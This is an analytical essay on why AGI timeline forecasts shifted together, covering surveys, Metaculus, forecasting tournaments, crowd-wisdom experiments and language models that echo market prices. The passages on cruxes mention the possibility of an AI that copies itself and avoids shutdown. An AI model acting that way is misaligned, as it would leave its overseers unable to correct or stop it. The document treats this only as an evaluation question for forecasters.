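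The same four outlets also presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. The model's website displayed forecasts based on Lifland's settings, as a note beside the graphs explained, but Kokotajlo was better known. The group accepted some blame for the confusion over statistics because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first.

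These mistakes were still circulating in the autumn. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published by Auton AI News, reported that Kokotajlo had "now" moved his predicted date for AGI. The article says he made the revision in January but presents it as his current view, which is inconsistent with his group's records.

| | Voss's article | AI Futures Project's records |
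|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's AGI median in April 2025 | 2027 | 2028 |
| His AGI median in January 2026 | 2034 | December 2030 |
| His date for automated coding in January 2026 | Early 2030s | Late 2029 |
| Change in April 2026 | Not mentioned | Automated coding by mid-2028, and AGI about 1.5 years sooner than before |
| Change in August 2026 | Not mentioned | Slightly sooner again |

Kokotajlo's AGI median had therefore moved later by about two and a half years, not seven, between April 2025 and January 2026. It moved back to around mid-2029 in April, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the group's timelines slightly more in August. When Voss's article appeared, Kokotajlo's most recent revisions had been in the opposite direction to its headline. The "early 2030s" date for automated coding also doesn't fit Kokotajlo's forecast at the time. It fits Lifland's, which was early 2032,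 so the article probably repeated the mix-up from January's coverage.

Voss knew about more recent events, because the article also discusses GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results from September 2026. Voss cites François Chollet, Marcus and two other researchers to support doubts that AGI is close. One of Chollet's remarks dates from 2024 and had recently recirculated, as Voss acknowledges. A reader could easily mistake this for a new wave of doubt among experts, although one of the main items was nine months old and another was about two years old.

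First-hand sources can also be out of date. In an AXRP interview released on 3 August 2026, Lifland gives 2032 as his median for automated coding and says he might move it earlier because of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out since his last official update. But he had already moved his median to mid-2030 in his April update, four months before the episode was released.

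## Separating shared evidence, recruitment and social influence

Between the summer of 2022 and December 2024, AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 18 years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the median date for the first general AI system moved nine years earlier on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

| When people forecast | HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | First general AI system, Metaculus |
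|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| Around 2020 | – | About 2070 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2040 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2039 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2042 | 2031 |
| July 2026 | – | October 2032 |

The survey dates come from Grace and colleagues, except for the latest survey's, which comes from Portfolio. The Metaculus dates come from Hadshar for 2022, Grace and colleagues for 2023 and 2025, and Metaculus's own list of questions for the last one. The 2070 figure is approximate. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts of this kind as having moved from 50 years away to five, and 2070 is 50 years after 2020.

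Respondents in 2016 put HLMI 45 years away, and those in 2024 put it 18 years away. Eight years of that 27-year difference are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are a change of forecast. The movement toward earlier dates has also partly reversed. By July 2026 the Metaculus date was a year or so later than at the start of 2025, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters lengthened their timelines during 2025 before shortening them again in 2026.

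There are four main explanations for why so many forecasts moved together, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What an analyst should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The same new evidence | Groups with little contact move at about the same time, soon after the evidence appears |
| Who joins or answers | The group's median moves although few individuals change their forecasts |
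| Persuasion and deference | People move towards forecasters they trust after contact with them, and follow them again if they reverse |
| Incentives | Public forecasts by people with something to gain move more than anonymous ones |

Shared evidence, recruitment and social influence can operate at the same time, but an analyst can sometimes rule one out in an individual case. For example, Eli Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2060 to 2031 in about four years, and recruitment can't explain a change in one person's forecast.

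### Evidence and social pressure arrived together

Researchers' median date for HLMI barely moved at first, coming forward by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the 2016 questions and again went to authors from two major machine-learning conferences. Another team surveyed researchers in 2019 but defined HLMI differently, so its date isn't comparable. That team's paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reports that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, much earlier than respondents had predicted in 2016. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about language models well before they did about HLMI.

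The median forecast then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, and this shared evidence could explain the change. Grace and colleagues also list other events from the same months, including two widely signed public letters about AI safety and the first moves by governments to regulate AI. Researchers saw hundreds of their colleagues say in public that they were worried, so social influence fits the timing equally well.

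Metaculus users shortened their AGI timelines sooner than AI researchers did. During the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, one team wrote that the site's date for AGI had dropped by 15 years "in recent months", to 2042, and gave GPT-3 and new image generators as the reason. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts that same summer still said 2060. Some of them had probably worked on similar systems, so if evidence were all that mattered, they should have updated at least as early as amateurs. Perhaps Metaculus users were following each other, or perhaps they were just paying more attention. They can revise a forecast whenever something happens, whereas a survey respondent may think about the question only when invited to take the survey. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would come.

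The survey's shorter-range questions offer a better test. If researchers had based their HLMI dates on progress on particular tasks, their forecasts for HLMI and for those tasks should have shifted by roughly the same proportion. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by one year on average, although 11 moved later. Since respondents expected most tasks within about ten years, one year is a change of about a tenth. The HLMI date moved earlier by about a third of the remaining time, and the date for full automation of labour by 48 years.

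Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the original survey moved later. Some of these later dates were unavoidable, because a task that people expected by 2020 has to be pushed back if nobody has done it by 2023. Still, something other than progress on these tasks moved the HLMI date. It may have been a general sense that AI was advancing quickly, which respondents could get from trying ChatGPT or listening to colleagues. Forecasts of distant dates also change more easily than forecasts of near ones, because so little evidence constrains them.

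Of the four explanations, incentives are the easiest to partly rule out. AI Impacts kept the answers anonymous and offered everyone the same $50, so a respondent gained nothing by naming an early date. The wish to attract investors or staff therefore can't directly explain an 18-year shift among these respondents. It could still matter indirectly if company leaders have commercial reasons to predict AGI soon and researchers hear those predictions.

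The people who run a survey have incentives too. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts responds that funding for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It adds that it spent about $100,000 on paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to then reintroduce it. The survey's leader wrote this defence, so readers may discount it a little. But the questions have hardly changed since 2016, and a consistent slant in their wording would affect the forecast dates in every survey more than the differences between surveys.

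### Who answers

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey. A change in the median can therefore come from researchers changing their minds or from different researchers answering. For a group whose size stays the same, the two add up as follows:

change in average = s × (change among those who stay) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' average − leavers' average)

where s is the share who stay. Take an invented group in which 60% stay and bring their dates forward by four years. The people who leave had an average date of 2060, and those who replace them have an average of 2040. The group's average comes forward by 2.4 years because of the members who stayed and eight because of the turnover, so by 10.4 in all. Anyone who saw only the headline would think the members had changed their minds by ten years.

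This could easily happen in a community that forms around a forecast. Someone who thinks AGI is near has more reason to take a job in AI safety than someone who thinks it is a century away, and someone who loses interest may leave without saying so.

The surveys are less exposed to this than a community is, because AI Impacts writes to every author it can find from a list of conferences and journals. It widened the list from two venues to six in 2023, the same year the median fell. But 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the two original venues, and their views were very similar to those of the whole sample. For full automation of labour, forecasts by authors from the old and new venues differed by about six years, far too little to explain the 48-year fall in the median.

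The response rate for AI Impacts' surveys was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and Portfolio gives 10% for the latest one. To see who was missing in 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't.

- Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
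- People with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate.
- People from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate.

A difference in response rates matters only if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently. Citation counts and time in the field made no significant difference to HLMI dates, but region did. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and made up about 39% of respondents. If they had responded at the normal rate, they would have made up about 46%, and the average date would have been less than a year earlier. Even if the survey had included none of these researchers in 2022 and only these researchers in 2023, the 11-year difference could not explain the whole 13-year fall.

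Critics worry more that AI safety researchers may be keener than others to answer. AI Impacts accepts that they probably are, and a handful of people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and just 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who had thought about them little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

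That check concerns risk, not dates, and a median can hide the influence of a small group. A rough calculation can limit how much such a group affected the dates. Suppose a tenth of the respondents were committed believers in short timelines who gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047. The combined forecast, which is an average of probabilities, was 50% for that year, so everyone else must have averaged about 46%. Removing the believers would make the date some years later. But they could explain the drop since 2022 only if they had been largely absent from the 2022 survey, and nothing suggests that they were.

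The most important absence may bias the results in the other direction. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because the companies publish less and less at the venues on AI Impacts' list. If their staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the surveys increasingly miss the people with the shortest timelines, and the true median has fallen further than the published one.

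### Comparing members with outsiders

To estimate a community's influence, an analyst can compare its members with similar people outside it. In another invented example, the members' median comes forward by 12 years between two surveys, and the outsiders' by eight. Whatever moved the outsiders presumably moved the members too, so eight of the 12 years need no special explanation. At most four years are a candidate for community influence:

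12 − 8 = 4

This holds only if both groups saw the same evidence. If the members were using AI coding agents every day and the outsiders weren't, some of the four years may reflect what the members learned from using them. Recruitment may also account for some of them. The analyst can check this by following only the people who were already members at the first survey. If their median moved ten years earlier, turnover produced two of the four years, and influence can explain at most the other two.

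The community may also have influenced the outsiders, as *AI 2027* probably did through the press. In that case the community caused some of the outsiders' eight-year shift too, and four years is too low a limit. The comparison also requires both groups to start from similar forecasts. Twelve years is two-thirds of the remaining time for a group that expects AGI in 18 years, while eight years is less than a fifth for a group that expects it in 43. The first group therefore moved 1.5 times as much as the second when measured in years, but more than three times as much when measured as a proportion of the remaining time.

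Real figures show that this method's result can depend heavily on the period chosen. This example treats Metaculus users as the community and the surveyed researchers as the outsiders, and sets aside the fact that they were forecasting different milestones. From 2022 to the start of 2025, the Metaculus date came forward by nine years and the researchers' date by 18, so the community's estimated influence is minus nine years. If the period starts around 2020 instead, the Metaculus date came forward by about 39 years and the researchers' still by about 18, so the estimate is about plus 21 years. The estimate changes because the Metaculus users had made most of their move before the researchers began theirs, and a comparison over one period can't show whether a group moved more or just earlier.

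### Four months of organised persuasion

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by bringing together people with different views and tracking their forecasts. If contact and argument readily change forecasts, the groups should converge.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters spent four months deliberating in teams, in four stages. The tournament rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably reversed, because Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters who answered a single question about AI.

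These were the median forecasts at the end of the tournament, on 31 October 2022:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

Advanced AI meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, answer expert questions, solve coding-interview problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game.

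After four months of incentives to persuade and be persuaded, the AI experts' median for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups disagreed on most of the tournament's subjects, and most of all on AI. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were few AI experts, and the 95% interval for their median runs from 0.49% to 10%. (One of the two numbers tends to get lost later. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put the chance of extinction near 3%, which is the AI experts' answer alone.)

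In their written reasons, the teams relied on both evidence and deference. One team said that its members differed mainly over whether to extend very recent trends or to remember 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. They had the same facts but disagreed about which to extrapolate from. The same team suggested deferring "somewhat" to Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus crowd, who had all thought hard about the question. It also cited the AI Impacts survey and Karnofsky's forecasts. Those forecasts drew partly on expert opinion and Cotra's model, so the team's sources overlapped, as those of Clarke's respondents did.

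The tournament also provides an example of selection. Participants could choose to forecast the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Of the AI experts who later filled in the institute's follow-up survey, five had answered this question during the tournament, and their median was 25%. In the follow-up, 23 AI experts answered it, and their median was 5%. Most likely, the few who had chosen to answer the first time were unusually confident of rapid growth. The experts are very unlikely to have lost faith in AI between the two forecasts, because ChatGPT came out during those months. The follow-up offered no rewards for accuracy, which may have made some difference, but the superforecasters' median hardly changed, at 2.75% and then 3%.

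### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the wider effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy also funded the project.

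The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
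| Concerned participants' median | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points. Measured in odds, the concerned group's forecasts were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Argument may explain little of even this modest convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. That attention was new evidence from outside the project. The organisers had also chosen people for their strong disagreement, and people chosen for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them.

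The project's method of recruiting the concerned group limits how far its findings apply to experts in general, because staff of a funder that takes AI risk seriously will mostly know experts who take it seriously too. These participants might also have found it awkward to change sides in front of colleagues and a possible future funder, though nothing in the results shows that they did. The recruitment method was still reasonable for studying why the two camps disagree, since that required people who really held each view.

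Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the cause of the disagreement. The groups also had similar views on whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics said 2450.

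The two groups used different frameworks to reach these dates. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after humans reached their continents. The groups may also have differed in temperament. The sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering emails, and some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experience. If a trait like that leads people both to join a community and to believe its forecasts, members' forecasts will differ from outsiders' even if the community never influences anyone.

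The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The best one they found for both sides was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress on many ordinary capabilities and AI's effects on the economy over the next few years were weak cruxes.

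Part of the reason for such a small effect is arithmetic. Let c be the chance a forecaster gives the event in question, p₁ her forecast if it happens and p₀ her forecast if it doesn't. Her forecast today should be

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose forecast is 25% and who thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, those two figures average 25%. If her opponent also gave the event a 20% chance, they should expect the gap between their forecasts to stay the same on average, unless one of the outcomes would change which of them had the higher forecast. A crux reduces the expected gap only to the extent that the two sides disagree about how likely the event is.

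Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This is about the closest the study comes to observing social influence directly, but a participant might follow her peers either because she wants to agree with them or because she trusts their reasoning and thinks they would change their minds only if they had learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but leave separating the two to future work.

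### Why months of argument might not produce agreement

Experts can remain divided even when nobody knows who said what, so pressure to keep up appearances doesn't seem to fully explain their disagreements. In late 2025, researchers at MIT ran a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI. According to IDM, when the experts listed their top three concerns, even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%.

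These experts disagreed about which dangers matter most, but the study's recruitment made it less likely to include people who thought none of the dangers mattered. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 269 of the study's 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only 4% of those who named their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company.

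It is tempting to blame stubbornness when people talk for two months and stay where they were. But people who respond perfectly well to evidence can remain far apart if they start far apart. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. Suppose the median sceptic and the median concerned participant both saw evidence of strength ten. The sceptic should go from 0.1% to about 1%, and the concerned participant from 25% to about 77%. Both would have responded correctly, and the gap between them would be three times as wide in percentage points. To bring the sceptic up to where the concerned participant began, the evidence would need a strength of more than 300, and an argument on a video call rarely has that.

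A stubborn sceptic who saw the same evidence might move her forecast only to 0.2%. An observer would find it hard to distinguish her from a fair-minded sceptic who thought the evidence was weak. The results of the tournament and the collaboration fit both descriptions.

The two projects are more informative about influence, but only influence between strangers from rival camps. Even with plenty of time and good arguments, these strangers barely changed each other's minds, so frameworks probably don't spread mainly through debate between people who hold different ones. Neither project tested influence among friends and colleagues. Someone who resists 80 hours of argument from opponents can still change her forecast after talking with a person she trusts. Laboratory experiments can separate these channels by controlling whose answers people see, but that is hard to do in an existing community.

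While looking for cruxes, the 22 participants estimated how much particular events would change their views. Most of the questions resolve by 2030, which should make it possible to detect stubbornness, at least in this group, by checking whether they change their views as much as they said they would. For example, the sceptics have already said roughly how worried they should be if METR or another organisation reports an AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown.

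## Estimating how many independent judgments a consensus contains

Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that all the forecasters share, whether it came from common evidence, recruitment or persuasion. If their errors are unrelated, averaging cancels most of the error. Real groups fall between these two cases, so anyone who averages their forecasts needs to know how similar the errors are.

### The effective number of judgments

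Suppose n forecasters are equally reliable and no more likely to be early than late, so each one's average squared error is the same variance, σ². Let r be the average correlation between two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. To find the variance of the group's average, add the n individual variances to the n(n − 1) covariances between pairs, each worth rσ², and divide by n²:

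variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Average correlation r | 10 experts | 50 experts | 1,000 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
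| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts' errors, r, is 0.3, 50 experts count as 3.2 independent ones and 1,000 experts as 3.3. However large the group, the number can't exceed 1/r. This is because each forecaster's error can be split into a shared part and a personal part. Here the shared part accounts for 30% of the average squared error, and averaging can remove only the other 70%.

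If a single forecaster's typical error is 15 years, the average of 50 independent forecasts would typically be off by about two years. If the forecasters' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be off by 8.4 years, and adding 950 similar experts would reduce that only to 8.2. Adding one outsider with unrelated errors would help more if her forecast got about 24% of the weight, raising the effective number of independent forecasts from 3.2 to 4.2. In a simple average, her forecast would get 1/51 of the weight, and the effective number would rise only to 3.3.

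The correlation r in this formula is between the experts' errors, not their forecasts. If fifty experts all forecast AGI in 2035 because good evidence points to that date, and AGI arrives then, they have made no shared error. Agreement alone is therefore not enough to estimate r.

### How convergence creates false confidence

The diversity prediction theorem describes what happens on a single question:

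crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people forecast AGI for 2030, 2032 and 2046, and it arrives in 2030. Their average is 2036, so the crowd's squared error is 36. The individual squared errors are 0, 4 and 256, which average 86.67. The forecasts lie 6, 4 and 10 years from their own average, so their variance is 50.67, and

36 = 86.67 − 50.67

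If the three then talk and revise their dates to 2035, 2036 and 2037, the average individual squared error falls to 36.67, less than half what it was, and the variance falls to 0.67. The crowd's squared error is still 36. All the individual improvement came from the person who had said 2046, while the other two moved away from the right answer. Anyone who sees only the revised dates will think the experts have narrowed the arrival to a three-year window, but the true date is outside it.

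The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't imply that a more diverse group is more accurate. If a fourth person joined the original three and forecast 2100, the variance would rise from 51 to 806, but the average forecast would move to 2052 and the crowd's squared error would rise from 36 to 484. Added diversity reduces the crowd's error only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the average individual squared error.

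### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested whether real groups converge like this. They recruited 144 students in Zurich for 12 sessions of 12 people. Each student gave five estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had recorded in 2006. On two questions they saw the group's average after each round, on two they saw everyone's estimates, and on two they saw neither. The experimenters paid students for accuracy, so conforming earned them nothing in itself.

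When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became much less diverse, but the group's error barely changed. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay nearer the edge of their range. In a perfectly centred group of 12, six estimates lie on each side of the truth, and seeing others' answers reduced the number on the smaller side by about one. These students nevertheless became more confident than those who had seen no answers.

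The choice of average also affected the result. The true number of murders was 198. The ordinary mean of the first estimates was 838, because a few people gave enormous answers. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so limits the effect of such answers, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean to judge the crowd but showed the students the ordinary mean. They suggest that seeing the higher figure led students to raise their estimates towards the truth, and that this may explain a slight improvement in those groups.

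Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people need to hear reasons as well as numbers. They asked American undergraduates 16 similar questions, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In two conditions, groups of eight to ten could discuss each question online for 90 seconds before answering again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 questions, while students who worked alone didn't improve on any. In groups whose members were paid for their own accuracy, the median error for the Earth's circumference fell from 20,500 miles to 7,099, perhaps because someone in the group knew the approximate figure.

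These scores measure individual accuracy, which can improve on average even when the crowd's accuracy doesn't, as the three AGI forecasts show. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they first seem to. The discussions also made people's answers more alike on over 80% of the questions.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, varied whose answers people could see during tasks such as guessing how many gumballs were in a jar. They randomly assigned people to online networks of 40 or to a control group whose members revised their answers alone. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of connections, while a few people in each centralised network had far more influence. According to Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, decentralised networks made the group's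 average more accurate. Centralised networks could make the group less accurate, depending on whether the influential people were right.

Groups can improve in this way if accurate people change their answers less than inaccurate ones do, which gives the accurate people more influence over the group's final answer. For example, the people who made the original AGI forecasts of 2030, 2032 and 2046 might each move towards the average of 2036. If the person who said 2030 moves 10% of the way, the person who said 2032 moves 20% and the person who said 2046 moves 70%, the new average is about 2034. If the true date is 2030, the crowd's squared error falls from 36 to 17. If the 2030 and 2046 forecasters swap their percentages, it rises to 54. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves more generally that influence helps when more accurate people have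 more power over the outcome and harms when they have less.

Lorenz's groups were also decentralised, since everyone received the same information. By this account, their averages should have improved more than they did. The two experiments used different questions, and 24 small groups per condition may have been too few to detect a modest gain.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. In Lorenz's data, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21.3% of the time. A group that followed one person picked at random would often have done better than one that converged on that mean.

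*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) notes that real social networks are usually highly centralised. AI forecasting probably is too, since respondents to Clarke's deference survey mostly named Ajeya Cotra, themselves or one of a few others. The decentralised networks that did well in the laboratory are therefore a poor guide to this field, where the accuracy of the consensus depends heavily on whether those few people are right.

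### Cascades and double counting

A group can go wrong even if every member reasons sensibly. Lorenz and colleagues cite two 1992 economic models of this, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both models, people decide one after another and see what earlier people chose, but not what those people knew.

Suppose forecasters take turns saying whether AGI will arrive before 2040. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Ann speaks first and follows her clue. Ben follows his too, because if it contradicts Ann's answer the evidence is evenly balanced. If Ann and Ben both say yes, Carla should also say yes whatever her own clue suggests, because two clues outweigh one. Her answer therefore reveals nothing about her clue. Everyone after her is in the same position and also says yes. This is an information cascade. (If Ann and Ben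 disagree, their answers cancel out and Carla starts afresh.)

The chance that the cascade settles on the wrong answer is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 15.5%

A majority vote among 1,000 people with independent clues would almost never be wrong, but a queue of 1,000 people in a cascade is about as reliable as a majority vote among five people who haven't heard each other.

AI forecasters often publish probabilities and reasons, which give readers much more information than a yes or no. Cascades are more likely in conversation, when someone says only that she has "short timelines" and the listener doesn't ask why.

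Double counting is probably more common, and it doesn't require anyone to ignore their own evidence. Imagine that ten forecasters each publish the midpoint between their own independent impression and the forecast of one well-known expert. A journalist then averages all eleven published forecasts. The expert's view gets a weight of

(1 + 10 × 0.5) / 11 = 55%

while each of the others gets less than 5%. If all eleven impressions are equally reliable and independent, the effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 3.1. The journalist has eleven names but about three judgments. If the expert later sees the average and takes it as support for her view, she will be counting her own opinion again.

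### Surveys, platforms and compute models

Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction platforms and compute models "independent" approaches that have all shifted towards earlier dates. The direction of change is much more consistent than the dates themselves, which they give as 2047 for the 2023 researcher survey, about 2033 for Metaculus in early 2026 and around 2030 for compute models with updated data. Some of that 17-year range comes from differences in definition. A platform needs a question that someone can resolve, and they think this makes its target narrower and its dates earlier.

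The disagreement is some evidence that the forecasts aren't simply copied from one another, but the methods still draw on a good deal of the same information. The faster progress that brought the compute models' dates forward also impressed survey respondents and Metaculus users, and one team in the 2022 tournament drew on sources of all three kinds. The methods could also share a bias. Sarma and colleagues mention an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, in which people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. If survey respondents and platform users both have this tendency, combining their forecasts won't remove the bias.

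Suppose that each method's result, taken alone, would triple the odds of an early arrival. Three independent methods with similar results would multiply the odds by 27. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the three would count as about 1.4 independent methods and multiply the odds by about 4.5, which is still more than one method would. This calculation assumes normally distributed errors, and 0.6 is a guess.

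A report that summarises these methods isn't another independent source. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo for feedback, but also Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly.

### Language models as a common source

Forecasters who have never met can now share errors because they consult the same language models. The models may in turn take their forecasts from prediction markets. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. When the test supplied market forecasts, GPT-4.5's answers correlated with them at 0.994. The median difference was half a percentage point, and 26 of its 122 answers matched the market exactly.

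The exact matches are stronger evidence of copying than the correlation, because two good forecasters could agree closely without copying but would be unlikely to give the same number so often. The copying improved GPT-4.5's score, since markets are usually accurate. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the Brier score of an older model, GPT-4o, improved from 0.122 to 0.085 on such questions when it was given the market's forecast. But averaging the market with a model that copies it gives the market nearly all the weight.

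Newer models may copy less. *ForecastGym* (2026) compared the forecasts that Google's Gemini made with and without seeing the market price, at 575 points where a price existed. When Gemini saw the price, its forecasts usually stayed on the same side of it but were about half as far away. For example, if the market price was 60%, a forecast of 40% would move to about 50%.

The original disagreements may have added little to the market's forecast, even though they were independent of it. The same study tested trades based on forecasts that four models made without seeing the market price. The trades lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar staked when sold at the next scoring point. When held until the questions resolved, their results were too noisy to distinguish from zero.

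In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that two groups are equal, and the human scores still dated from 2024.

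Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were forecasting for themselves or "aggregating market prices with extra steps". It described a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market at predicting American interest-rate decisions. The system's explanation for one meeting was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment is a competitor, but its objection is a good one. Hiding the market price from a model may not be enough, because Bastani and colleagues note that more capable models could search for the relevant market without being told to.

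Parity gives people a good reason to consult these systems, which is also how a common error could spread. Suppose 50 forecasters have independent errors, and each starts giving 40% of the weight to the same model, which is as accurate as they are and makes unrelated errors. The correlation between their new errors is

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31

Each forecaster's average squared error falls by nearly half, so each benefits from consulting the model. But the squared error of the group's average becomes about eight times as large, because the forecasters now share the model's mistakes and averaging doesn't cancel them out. If the 50 forecasters were already making the same mistakes, the model could instead improve the group's average.

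Different models may also make the same mistakes. A leaderboard can't show whether they do, because two systems with the same Brier score might fail on the same questions or on different ones. Systems with different names may also share components, since Cassi combines several models and the forecasting company Torchcast uses commercial language models alongside its own. Sarma and colleagues drafted their report with help from three companies' models and watched for "shared blind spots across models". They found no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but this was an editorial check that didn't measure r.

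### Keeping judgments separate

The simplest remedy is for each forecaster to write down an independent impression before any discussion. She can then publish both that impression and a revised forecast. The independent impressions are better for averaging, but the revised forecast is probably better for anyone who must rely on one person. If she published only her independent impression, readers would lose what she learned from others, which the discussion experiment suggests can be a lot. An independent impression is also hard to form, because she has to set aside opinions she has been hearing for years.

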